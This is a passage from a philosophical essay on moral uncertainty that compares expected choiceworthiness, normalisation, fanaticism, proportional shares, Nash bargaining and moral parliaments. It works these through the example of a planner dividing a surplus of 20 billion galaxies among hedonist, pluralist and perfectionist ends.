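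### The view that moral uncertainty is irrelevant

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, attributes another view that needs no common scale to Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson. They hold that people ought to do what the true moral theory requires, whatever they believe about it. On this view, if hedonium is worthless, a planner who filled 20 billion galaxies with it did something terrible, however carefully she weighed her credences. Weatherson also thinks it is a kind of fetishism to be moved by a wish to do whatever is right, since a good person is moved by the things that make acts right, such as other people's happiness.

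Greaves and Ord find the first point "singularly unhelpful" to someone who doesn't know which theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues have a stronger reply. Suppose that every theory someone finds at all credible forbids one act and permits another, and she chooses the forbidden act. She seems to have chosen badly, even if by luck the act was right. Tarsney explains this as a failure of rationality, which he thinks requires people to act on their beliefs about the value of their options. A defender of Harman's view could accept all of this and say that it concerns rationality, not morality. The planner's question would remain, because she is asking how to choose sensibly when she doesn't know what is right.

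The charge of fetishism seems weak against a planner of this sort, because she may care about pleasure and friendship for their own sakes and be unsure how much each matters.

### Three methods and two policies

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare ways of putting moral theories on a common scale, using three utilitarian views with a credence of one third each. The first view puts no limits on value, the second puts both an upper and a lower limit on it, and the third puts only an upper limit on it. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view.

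| Outcome | No limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia across the three views is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. The planner should therefore prefer a 54% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, to guaranteed common-sense utopia. But this result depends on treating the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three views, a choice MacAskill and Moorhouse call entirely arbitrary.

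Range normalisation treats the gap between the worst and best feasible futures as the same size on every view. Both of these rules depend on the size of the affectable universe, which astronomers began to realise around the 1920s is over a billion times larger than they had thought. A planner using either rule would have responded by giving the unlimited view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices whose effects were no larger than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this absurd, and it does seem strange for a moral view to lose influence because there is more for it to apply to.

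Variance normalisation rescales the values each moral view assigns to outcomes so that every view's values have the same standard deviation under a given probability distribution over those outcomes. Its defenders like it because no view then has higher stakes than another in general. But someone has to choose the distribution, and the results can be sensitive to that choice.

Pairwise comparison matches the views two at a time, based on what they claim. The view with no limits and the view with only an upper limit both count suffering in full, so it is natural to treat them as agreeing on how bad the worst future is. MacAskill and Moorhouse support this by imagining the upper limit falling until only suffering counts. A utilitarian and someone who cares only about suffering seem to agree about how bad suffering is. The two limited views seem to agree about good futures, since the reasons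 for setting the upper limit at a particular level apply to both. Linking these two comparisons makes the best feasible future worth 10,000 on the unlimited view and 1 on each of the others. Matching the unlimited view directly with the limited views on the value of common-sense utopia would give 8,000 instead of 10,000, so the result doesn't depend much on making the comparison through suffering.

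MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the methods to two policies. A safety-focused policy leads to a near-best future with probability 0.05, common-sense utopia with probability 0.9 and extinction with probability 0.05. An upside-focused policy leads to a near-best future with probability 0.7, extinction with probability 0.2 and a dystopia with probability 0.1. The next table gives the average values calculated from the figures above, assuming that the near-best future is worth as much as the best one and that the dystopia is the worst one. Values can only be meaningfully compared within a row.

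| What counts equally on every view | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap from the worst to the best future | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation, with the four outcomes equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Pairwise agreement | 167 | 1,667 |

Under the first method, the upside-focused policy is far worse than extinction, and under the last it is ten times as good as the safety-focused one. Every row uses the same probabilities, credences and three views. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's own calculation, which uses different assumptions about the distribution, the two policies are nearly equal under variance normalisation, with safety slightly ahead.

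They tentatively conclude that views without an upper limit should have more weight when every option is better than extinction, because variance normalisation and pairwise comparison both imply that more is at stake for those views. One objection they mention is that someone who held an unlimited view but didn't yet know how large her universe was would gladly give up influence in small worlds for more influence in worlds where far more value is possible. If ours is one of the smaller worlds, perhaps her view should have little influence here.

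### What the scale does to a reserve

When the surplus was worth 1 under every theory, a satiable pluralism with a credence of 0.3 and k at one millionth of the surplus got about 266,000 galaxies alongside a linear hedonism with a credence of 0.5. Now suppose that S times as much is at stake under hedonism. Each galaxy of hedonium counts S times as much as before, so the pluralist end should get

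x = k × log(600,000/S),

and it gets nothing once S reaches 600,000. The fraction of its possible value that the pluralist end achieves is 1 − S/600,000.

| Stakes under hedonism, relative to pluralism | Galaxies for the pluralist end | Share of its possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266,000 | 99.9998% |
| 1,000 | 128,000 | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 36,000 | 83% |
| 300,000 | 14,000 | 50% |
| 600,000 or more | 0 | 0% |

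One natural way of matching the theories gives a factor even larger than 600,000. Suppose the hedonist and the pluralist agree about how much good the first well-used galaxy does, and disagree only about whether later galaxies do as much. If the pluralist's value curve kept its initial slope, it would reach its ceiling at one millionth of the surplus. Under hedonism the value does keep rising at that rate, so the whole surplus is worth a million times as much as it is under pluralism, and the reserve disappears.

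On this match, a satiable end gets a reserve only if the planner has more credence in its theory than in the linear one. Reversing the two credences would give the pluralist end about 10,000 galaxies and 40% of its possible value. Variance normalisation instead favours the satiable end. If every share from none to all is equally likely, the satiable theory's values hardly vary, because almost any share satisfies it. Rescaling then puts about 400 times more at stake under pluralism than under hedonism, and the reserve grows to about 386,000 galaxies.

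The argument for a reserve was that it takes only a tiny fraction of the surplus from the hedonist, but Häggström attacked this kind of reasoning. If the first galaxy is worth the same under both theories, his objection succeeds, because 266,000 galaxies of hedonium are worth more under hedonism than the pluralist end could ever be worth under pluralism. Anyone who wants to keep the reserve must either justify a scale on which the whole surplus matters about equally under each theory, or give a reason for the reserve that doesn't depend on expected value.

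The objection from cosmology does little to weaken the first of these options. If the surplus were a billion times larger and the planner still valued the whole of it at 1 under each theory, the reserve would rise only from 266,000 galaxies to about 681,000. A rule that gives absurd results for choices of a fixed size is much less troubling when the planner is dividing the whole surplus.

### Large populations and the total view

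Greaves and Ord show that the total view tends to prevail as populations grow, whatever scale someone uses to compare the theories, as long as that scale doesn't change with population. They start with the addition of one person whose life is good but below average. Suppose this person has a well-being of 10 and joins N others who average 50. The addition is a gain of 10 on the total view and a loss of about 40/N on the average view.

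Suppose a planner has only 0.01 credence in the total view, 0.99 in the average view, and a scale that multiplies the average view's values by a billion. With 10 billion people, the credence-weighted loss on the average view is about 4 and the gain on the total view is 0.1, so she should not add the person. With a trillion people, the loss falls to about 0.04 while the gain stays at 0.1, so she should add the person. A larger multiplier or a smaller credence in the total view only raises the population at which the answer changes.

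The same thing happens if she also gives credence to variable-value views, or to the view that only present people matter, or that only people who will exist whatever we do matter. In each case the disagreement with the total view shrinks to zero as N grows. Greaves and Ord find similar results for choices that risk extinction, and for sacrifices by people on Earth to start civilisations on other planets, the case closest to the surplus. If she also has credence in critical-level theories, one of those may dominate instead. From rough calculations, Greaves and Ord suggest that real populations may well be large enough for this to happen.

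If the scale is fixed, the reserve contains the same number of galaxies however many there are to share, and every galaxy beyond that number goes to a linear end. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* reaches the related result that, with enough people beyond our influence, the average view ranks our options almost as a critical-level theory would. This result does not require combining theories.

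Greaves and Ord point out that expected choiceworthiness commits even people with very little credence in the total view to something like the Repugnant Conclusion. They have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason to reject expected choiceworthiness. The result is uncomfortable, but it comes from the idea, which seems right in small cases, that a theory should have more influence when more is at stake if it is true.

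### Fanaticism between theories

The same feature allows a theory that is almost certainly false to determine the choice. Baker imagines a moderate theory, with a credence of 0.99999, that values one option at 10 and a second at 5. A fanatical theory, with a credence of 0.00001, values the same options at 5 and 1,000,000. Their expected values are about 10 and 15, so the planner should choose the second option even though she is nearly certain that it is worse.

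If the stakes are equal, a very unlikely linear theory could receive almost the whole surplus and its satiable rivals would still be nearly fulfilled. But if that theory has a credence of one in a million and a trillion times as much is at stake under it as under its rivals, its end receives every galaxy, including the reserve for a pluralism with a credence of 0.3.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) formally define fanaticism in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. A rule for combining theories is fanatical at a given level of credence if, for any set of theories and options, we could add theories whose total credence is no higher than that level and which alone would determine the ranking of the options. Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however low.

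MacAskill and colleagues reply that fanaticism is also a problem under uncertainty about facts, so the best solution there will probably work for moral uncertainty too. Baker argues that the known solutions do not carry over. One of them is to put a ceiling on value, but a planner who is unsure about morality can't insist that every theory has a ceiling, because the total view, which she thinks might be true, has none.

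She could put the ceiling into her own attitude to risk instead. Baker tries the function 100 × tanh(x/100), which rises with choiceworthiness x but never reaches 100. In his example the moderate theory's favourite option now wins, by 9.97 to about 5. But suppose a theory with a credence of 0.49 has 100,000 at stake and one with a credence of 0.51 has 10,000. The function turns both figures into almost exactly 100, so the second theory wins by 51 to 49, although the first has ten times as much at stake. She may also doubt that this much caution is justified. If she gives some credence to maximising expected choiceworthiness without a ceiling, the enormous stakes return when she chooses between the two rules.

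Some philosophers think that we may ignore possibilities we know to be false, even if we give them a little credence. This would let us dismiss a mugger who promises astronomical rewards for a wallet. But Baker doubts that anyone knows all high-stakes moral theories to be false. Some respected philosophers have held that certain acts are absolutely forbidden, which can be read as treating them as infinitely bad. If we also give some credence to a theory that treats the same act as infinitely good, the act's expected value is undefined.

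A universal scale makes the problem worse, since every theory then has amplified versions on which the same things matter a thousand or a trillion times as much. Greaves and Ord would give very low credence to these "hysterical" versions. But if a planner halves her credence each time the stakes rise tenfold, each version adds five times as much to the expected value as the one before, and the total has no limit. Baker adds that an amplified theory gives the same verdicts as the original for the same reasons, so it is hard to find evidence against it. But amplification alone need not change how the surplus is divided. Hedonism, pluralism and perfectionism all have amplified versions, and if the planner spreads her credence over each theory's versions in the same pattern, with a finite average amplification, the expected stakes of every theory rise by the same factor.

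Normalisation prevents fanaticism by giving theories with equal credence equal influence. Baker objects that it also removes differences in stakes that ought to matter. His example is someone torn between Peter Singer's view that we must give a great deal to people in desperate need and Dudeism, whose main teaching is to take it easy. Normalisation gives bowling the same claim on this person's time and money as saving lives.

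Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with a statistic less sensitive to extreme values. One candidate is a trimmed average, which leaves out the highest and lowest valuations of each option up to a set share of credence, perhaps a tenth at each end. This stops theories whose total credence is below the set share from dominating, but not those above it. It also means that a 9% chance of enormous stakes might be ignored. The other candidate is the credence-weighted median, which they prove is never fanatical. They acknowledge that once a theory has more than half of a person's credence, the median ignores all the others, whatever is at stake.

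The median also gives strange advice about the surplus. Suppose we have credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 in three linear theories with equal stakes. No theory has a majority but any two do, so the median value of a division is the middle one of the three shares. That share is largest when two ends each get half of the galaxies and the third gets none. The median is the same whichever end is left out, even if it is the most likely one.

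Baker suspects that no rule that maximises an expectation can be sensitive to stakes without becoming fanatical. He notes that My Favourite Theory, Harman and Weatherson's view, and a parliament of imagined delegates who bargain on behalf of the theories all avoid fanaticism. My Favourite Theory does so by ignoring stakes, which is what went wrong in Susan's case. Bargaining also needs no common scale, but each delegate still cares how much her own theory would lose.

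## Dividing by credence, by bargaining or by an imagined parliament

A planner who doubts that hedonism, pluralism and perfectionism can be compared on a common scale could give each theory a share of the surplus equal to her credence in it. With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three ends would get ten, six and four billion galaxies. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call this principle Proportionality. It holds that someone with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends.

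Kaczmarek and colleagues support dividing resources in proportion to credence mainly with a case they call Torn Up. Jane is about to give away her fortune. One theory she finds credible tells her to pay for deworming pills for children in distant countries, and another tells her to support soup kitchens near her home. She has lost many nights' sleep over the question and still can't decide. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should give to both in proportion to her credences, and they suspect that most people would agree.

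Maximising expected choiceworthiness leads to a different division. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse holds. Each dollar she moves from soup to deworming gains four units on the first theory and loses four on the second, an expected gain of 0.8, so she should move every dollar. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that expected choiceworthiness supports a proportional split only by coincidence, for example when returns diminish at exactly the right rate.

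They admit that two features of Torn Up make a split attractive. Soup kitchens don't interfere with deworming, and on both theories the gift is the most important decision Jane will face. The surplus has the second feature only if all the theories are linear. If a few hundred thousand galaxies would nearly satisfy a pluralist, the pluralist should care much more about who gets those than about who gets the other 20 billion or so.

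### Betting on a biased coin

Dividing the surplus in proportion to credence looks like the mistake psychologists call probability matching. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a player wins a dollar for each correct call. Over 1,000 tosses, she should win about $600 if she always calls heads, but about $520 if she calls heads 60% of the time and tails 40% of the time. Similarly, if we have 50% credence in hedonism and 30% and 20% in two rival views, a proportional split gives the right end an expected 38% of the surplus. Giving everything to hedonism would raise that to 50%.

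Matching is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the player must stake all her money on every toss, dividing it between heads and tails, and the winning side pays double. If she puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails, each toss multiplies her money by 1.2 or 0.8. After 600 heads and 400 tails, she has more than 500 million times what she started with. If she puts everything on heads, the first tail leaves her with nothing. Betting in proportion to the probabilities gives the fastest long-run growth here because the winnings multiply from one toss to the next.

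This doesn't justify Proportionality, because a planner divides the surplus once and has no later round in which to reinvest. She could choose to value shares by their logarithm, as the multiplying player in effect does, but the proportional split would then depend on that choice, and she would need a reason to make it.

A better reply, from Kaczmarek and colleagues, is that a casino measures every win in dollars. The figures of 38% and 50% depend on counting a galaxy of hedonium, if hedonism is true, as just as great a success as a pluralist galaxy, if pluralism is true. A planner who thinks such comparisons are meaningless can't say that matching loses anything. But someone who accepts even rough comparisons will find the objection strong, and most people seem to accept some. For example, they would think that a theory on which an act is murder has more at stake than one on which it is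 slightly rude.

### Shares that work against each other

Kaczmarek and colleagues raise two objections to their own principle. One is that it gives no advice when there is nothing to divide. In their version of the trolley problem, someone can save two strangers only by pushing a man under a trolley, and she has 10% credence in a theory on which she should. She must either push him or not, so she can't give that theory a 10% share. This objection matters little for a planner with 20 billion galaxies, who can divide them as finely as she likes.

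The other objection is that when each theory directs its own share, the combined result can be one that every theory condemns. In Mining Safari, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and both shafts are flooding. Using all the bricks to block one shaft saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills all the animals. A person with equal credence in counting all animals equally and in counting a canary as a quarter of a giraffe would divide the bricks if she followed Proportionality literally.

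To fix this, Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that each theory has a representative, who owns a share of the resources in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like, or make a deal if it is better for everyone involved. They call this Moral Marketplace Theory. In Torn Up there is no deal to make, so Jane splits her money.

A case called Procreation shows how a deal can help. Jane is evenly torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. The utilitarian representative would fund fertility treatment and the anti-natalist would fund contraception, so their gifts would cancel out. Both think malaria nets do some good. Kaczmarek and colleagues value the result at 10f − 10c + 3m for the utilitarian and −10f + 10c + 3m for the anti-natalist, where f, c and m are the shares that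 go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. An even split between fertility treatment and contraception is worth 0 to both, and giving everything to malaria nets is worth 3 to both, so the representatives should agree on malaria nets.

Plant (2022) developed an earlier version of this idea in *Wheeling and dealing*, and Lloyd, one of his co-authors, has worked it out in more detail in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. On Lloyd's account, moral theories hold property rights over a person's resources in proportion to her credences in them. He considers how these holdings could change through trade, contracts about later decisions, and new evidence that changes her credences.

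For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket instead of a share. In Mining Safari, a coin toss between the two shafts has an expected value of 15 for the representative who counts animals equally and 7.5 for the one who doesn't. Leaving both shafts open is worth 16 and 8, so both agree to do that. In the trolley case they reach no deal, and the lottery would have a one in ten chance of killing George. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also suggest choosing whichever option the lottery would be most likely to select, which spares George.

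### The Nash solution

Often several deals would be better for everyone than no deal, and the representatives need a way to choose one. The mathematician John Nash proposed the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains, where a gain is the difference between the value of the deal and the value of the disagreement point, meaning whatever happens if talks fail. He showed that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

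- Changing the units in which a party measures value makes no difference.
- No other available deal is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing a deal that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give theories unequal influence by raising each gain to the power of the credence. If d is the value of the disagreement point under each theory, the planner should choose the division that maximises

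(v₁(x₁) − d₁)^0.5 × (v₂(x₂) − d₂)^0.3 × (v₃(x₃) − d₃)^0.2.

Suppose value is linear under all three theories, and no end gets anything if talks fail. The product is then x₁^0.5 × x₂^0.3 × x₃^0.2. Giving everything to hedonism scores 0, because the other two factors are 0. Equal thirds score 0.333 and a 60/25/15 split scores 0.350. The highest score is 0.357, for a 50/30/20 split. If the planner measured pluralist value in units a thousand times smaller, every division's score would be about 7.9 times higher, but the best division would be the same. Bargaining therefore supports proportional shares for linear ends, and it doesn't need a common scale of value to do so.

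The Nash solution is very different if pluralism and perfectionism are satiable, with k at one millionth of the surplus. The hedonistic end then gets nearly everything, and the pluralist and perfectionist ends get about 266,000 and 258,000 galaxies. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gave the same reserves when equal amounts were at stake under each theory, but it stopped giving the pluralist a reserve once 600,000 times as much was at stake under hedonism. The Nash solution gives the pluralist 266,000 galaxies whatever the ratio. So if the planner accepts bargaining between theories as a guide to what she should do, she has a defence of the reserve to which Häggström's complaint about fractional losses doesn't apply.

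### What happens without a deal

Real negotiators know what will happen if they walk away, but the theories that a planner is weighing aren't really negotiating. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that she simply has to choose a disagreement point, the outcome if no deal is reached, that gives sensible results. They suggest three kinds: the worst available outcome for each theory, a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding everything equals the planner's credence in it, and some outside standard, such as doing nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues add a fourth, in which each representative keeps the share she owns.

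If all three ends are linear and the worst outcome for each theory is getting no galaxies, these methods all lead to a 50/30/20 split, or to a lottery that is equally good by every theory's standards. If pluralism and perfectionism are satiable, the choice of method can matter a great deal.

| If talks fail | Hedonistic end | Pluralist end | Perfectionist end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end gets any galaxies | 99.997% | 0.0013% | 0.0013% |
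| A lottery weighted by credence gives everything to one end | 99.997% | 0.0013% | 0.0012% |
| Each representative keeps her own share | 50% | 30% | 20% |

A 30% share and a 30% chance of everything are worth the same to someone with linear values. To the satiable pluralist, the share is worth more than three times as much, because it fulfils her end for certain. If she faces a lottery, she will trade nearly all her claims for a guaranteed 266,000 galaxies. If she already owns six billion galaxies, her end is secure, so she gains nothing by trading with the hedonist.

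Keeping the other galaxies does the pluralist almost no good, so the hedonist could get them in return for almost any favour, such as a promise to help pluralist worlds in a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. A pluralist who got no benefit from extra galaxies would be indifferent to giving them up. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which George could buy his dream car or give the money to charity, and the common-sense morality he mostly believes in permits either. They say both choices are then appropriate, and they count this freedom as an advantage of their theory. With billions of galaxies, it means the theory may not settle whether half the surplus should become hedonium.

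The disagreement point can also give weight to outcomes nobody wants. Suppose a universe full of torture is worth −1 on all three theories, as bad as getting the whole surplus is good. If the planner uses each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, the Nash solution becomes 87.5% for hedonism, 12.5% for pluralism and nothing for perfectionism. Perfectionism loses four billion galaxies merely because torture is possible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt notice a problem of this kind in a grant-maker's choice between four proposals, one of which is worse than another by the standards of both theories he is considering. They suggest first removing any option that another option beats on every theory, then using each theory's worst outcome among those that remain. This removes torture, and the split returns to 50/30/20.

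A different disagreement point could let a very unlikely theory take everything. Suppose hedonism has a credence of 0.99 and a fringe theory has 0.01, and both value resources linearly. If failed talks would be a hundred times as bad under hedonism as the whole surplus is good, and would be neutral under the fringe theory, the fringe theory gets the whole surplus. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state the general condition for this and say it is unclear whether real cases meet it. A planner who picks a disagreement point to avoid such results is using her own judgement about what is fair, and it is hard to see how the bargaining then justifies that judgement.

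### One bargain or twenty billion

The result also depends on how many decisions the representatives bargain over at once, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. They imagine Jenny, who gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and a common-sense view. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing extinction. If she handles the choices separately, the bargaining solution is to flip a coin for each. If she handles them together, the common-sense view can decide the killing, which matters most on that view, and utilitarianism can decide the donation.

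The surplus shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the three representatives bargain over one galaxy at a time, and no end gets the galaxy if they fail to agree. One galaxy is so small compared with k, which is 20,000, that the pluralist's value curve is almost straight across it. If she already has ten million galaxies, the next one is worth almost nothing to her, but the Nash solution does not depend on the scale of each party's values, so she still gets 30% of every galaxy. She ends up with six billion galaxies from twenty billion separate bargains, compared with 266,000 from a single bargain over all of them.

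Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily hold both of her choices in mind, so she should bargain over them together, but nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life. By this standard, a planner who controls the whole surplus should make one bargain. Many generations of settlers who each control a little would make many bargains, even if they all had the same credences.

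Wei Dai raises a version of the problem that concerns time, and in a 2019 forum thread, *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, he calls it a central open problem for such models. Suppose the representatives could have made deals before anyone knew how big the universe was. A representative with linear values would have offered her share of any universe as small as ours for more of the vastly bigger ones. A satiable representative would have accepted, since she needs only a little of the bigger ones. If the planner honours that deal, the linear theories get nothing in our universe. The linear representative could reply that no such deal took place and that she can only decide on plans open to her now. But the representatives and all their other deals are imaginary too.

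### Delegates and votes

Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2009 that a morally uncertain person should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and should do what the parliament decides. A forum post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, calls the method under-specified and invites readers to work together to make it precise. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, argue that it avoids many objections to other methods but, like real politics, can produce cyclical preferences.

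Majority voting on the surplus would not produce a stable division. Suppose three delegations, none with a majority, care only about their own shares. A division of 50/50/0 among hedonism, pluralism and perfectionism loses to 0/60/40, since the pluralists and perfectionists both gain. That loses to 50/0/50, which loses to 60/40/0. Every division loses to some other, because two delegations can always take galaxies from a third.

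Newberry and Ord suggest proportional-chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A delegation with 51% of the seats can no longer ignore the rest, so every delegation has a reason to bargain. But Newberry and Ord don't want a person's actions to depend on chance. The delegates negotiate as though the vote were a lottery, and the person then takes the option that was most likely to win.

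If the ends are linear, this last step eliminates the compromise. Hedonist delegates think a 50% chance of everything is as good as half of the galaxies for certain, so they gain nothing by agreeing to a split, and neither do the other delegations. Each votes for its own end, hedonism gets the most votes, and the planner turns the whole surplus into hedonium, as under best-guess allocation. If value is slightly concave, say x^0.9, every delegation prefers a guaranteed 50/30/20 split to the lottery, and they would agree on something close to it. With the same value function, maximising expected choiceworthiness gave 99.4% to hedonism. A slight curvature that the planner might not know about can therefore move a parliament from no split to a wide one.

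*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) reports a similar collapse in an experiment that trained a simple software agent on a trolley problem. The agent could let the trolley hit a group of between one and ten people or divert it towards one person. Two voters, one for a utilitarian theory and one for a theory that condemned actively causing harm, learned by trial and error how to spend a budget of votes. When there was only one decision, both voters spent all their votes on it, and the theory with more credence prevailed however many people were in danger. When a second trolley problem followed the first, the voters learned to save votes for whichever problem mattered more to their theory, and the outcome began to depend on the number of people.

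Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once, and the training was often unstable. Still, the result is what one would expect from voters who have no reason to save their votes. Dividing the surplus is a single decision, and no later vote could matter as much, at least to delegates with linear values. That makes it a poor setting for this kind of compromise.

Taking the lottery literally would avoid best-guess allocation, but it could lead to catastrophe. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine an action that theories with 99.9% of the credence consider catastrophic and that a theory with the other 0.1% strongly favours. An agent that holds a new lottery for every decision will eventually take that action, and the chance of this is about 63% over a thousand lotteries. Under a proportional split, the same fringe theory would be certain to get 20 million galaxies but would have no chance of deciding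 what happens to the rest.

Lotteries look better when many people each control a small share. If 20 billion settlers each controlled one galaxy and used a lottery weighted 50/30/20, the total would almost certainly be within a few hundred thousand galaxies of a 50/30/20 split, without anyone having to coordinate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this defence of randomising but resist it, because they think philosophers should first work out what a single person should do about moral uncertainty, and only then ask which rules have good effects when everyone follows them.

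### Philanthropists who divide by worldview

Something like Proportionality already guides a great deal of charitable giving. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker set up to give away the billions that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have pledged to charity, adopted an approach its co-founder Holden Karnofsky named worldview diversification. A worldview is a combination of moral and factual beliefs, such as the belief that animals matter a great deal and that campaigns can improve their lives. Open Philanthropy considers how plausible several worldviews are and sets aside some money for each. Kaczmarek and colleagues still described this as its approach in August 2025, but they called the stated rationale "somewhat imprecise" and complained that philosophers had hardly examined the practice.

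Open Philanthropy's practice is weaker evidence for Proportionality than its scale suggests. Any very large donor has reason to spread its grants even if it simply maximises expected value, because good opportunities run out. A planner dividing the surplus never runs out of them if the ends are linear. Open Philanthropy also makes grants every year and can change its allocations as it learns, whereas the planner might have no second chance. Finally, an organisation may set aside money for several worldviews without matching the amounts to its credences, and Kaczmarek and colleagues say only that Open Philanthropy's giving is apparently proportional.

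### Counting theories

Proportional shares avoid the problem My Favourite Theory has when one theory is split into many slightly different versions. If 98 versions of pluralism have a credence of 0.01 each and hedonism has 0.02, the pluralist versions together get 98% of the galaxies. The Nash solution with credences as exponents also avoids the problem if the versions recommend the same thing, because x^0.15 × x^0.15 equals x^0.3.

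Other ways of dividing influence among theories can fail the test. Ecoffet and Lehman start with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Suppose each theory has a budget equal to its credence, and casting v votes uses v² of that budget. Utilitarianism can cast √0.6 votes, about 0.77, and deontology √0.4, about 0.63, so utilitarianism wins. Now suppose deontology comes in two kinds, each with a credence of 0.2, that give the same advice in this case. Each can cast √0.2 votes, and together they have about 0.89, so deontology wins. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards. The two kinds of deontology together then cast as many weighted votes as deontology would as a single theory.

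The marketplace theory has a milder form of the problem. Kaczmarek and colleagues set the starting shares by credence, then divide the representatives' gains from trade using Nash's original formula, which has no exponents. Splitting a theory in two doesn't change its total starting share, but it gives the theory two representatives. In a bargain between two theories over a fixed gain, each would get half. If one of them had two identical representatives, the formula would count its gain twice, and it would get two-thirds. Using credences as exponents removes this advantage, so the flaw is only in this version of the theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard the choice between the two formulas as unimportant for their purposes, but it would matter if the gains from trade were large.

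### Why a false theory should get anything

If pluralism is true, a 50/30/20 split gives fourteen billion galaxies to false theories. The losing side in a real parliament has a claim to some influence because it consists of people, whom others can treat unfairly, but nobody wrongs a theory such as hedonism by ignoring it. Kaczmarek and colleagues follow MacAskill, who compared moral uncertainty with finding the best compromise among people who want different things. That comparison explains why the same formulas might apply to both problems, but the fairness that makes compromise attractive among people doesn't obviously extend to theories.

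One reply is that the planner doesn't know which theory is false. Any method that uses her credences, including maximising expected choiceworthiness, lets false theories influence what she does. Only a view like Harman's or Weatherson's, which ignores her credences, gives them no influence. But this doesn't explain why a theory's influence should take the form of a share of the galaxies, since she could weigh every theory and still give all the galaxies to one, as a jury weighs both sides' evidence and returns a single verdict.

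Kaczmarek and colleagues say that their theory builds in Proportionality, so they can't use it as independent support for the principle. Their case therefore depends heavily on the intuition about Torn Up. Null's experiment gives some reason to distrust that intuition. Her donors split their gifts among similar charities mostly for the pleasure of giving, so people may not be responding to moral disagreement when they split the money in Torn Up. A better test would ask whether people still want to divide the money when somebody else is giving it and they get no credit.

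The theory also needs no common scale and resists fanaticism, advantages that don't depend on Torn Up. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness might have to give it all her money, even if she thinks the claim is very unlikely. Under their theory, the charity gets no more than her credence warrants. A theory with a credence of one in a million would likewise get 20,000 galaxies, even if its adherents thought a trillion times as much was at stake as anyone else did.

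Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their working paper that maximising expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining, but in the published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they say that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. For the surplus, the choice between the two methods depends mostly on whether the planner can compare stakes across theories. If she can, then under linear values a proportional split gives up about a quarter of the expected value of hedonium when the stakes are equal, and she needs to say what she gains in return. If she can't, she has no such loss to justify, but she still has to choose a disagreement point, and with satiable ends that choice can change the allocation by ten billion galaxies.

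## Hybrid uses, trade and the division of space

Every division of the surplus discussed so far gives each galaxy to a single end. A planner might instead find one use that scores well under several theories, or find that different galaxies best serve different ends.

### One use for several ends

Take the planner with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in hedonism, pluralism and perfectionism, and suppose that value is linear in resources and equal amounts are at stake under all three. Turning everything into hedonium has an expected value of 0.5, and no division of the galaxies among the three pure uses can do better. Now suppose engineers could fill the galaxies with minds that are very happy, love one another and carry out enormous projects, and that by each theory's standards such a galaxy is worth 0.7 times as much as the best possible one. This hybrid use has an expected value of 0.7.

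The hybrid also beats a 50/30/20 split, even without a common scale for comparing the theories, because it secures 0.7 of the possible value under each theory, while the split secures 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Whether the hybrid beats hedonium depends on the stakes, because a hedonist would lose 0.3 by switching to the hybrid. If twice as much is at stake under hedonism as under each of the other theories, the hybrid scores 1.05 and hedonium 1. If three times as much is at stake, hedonium scores 1.5 and the hybrid 1.4.

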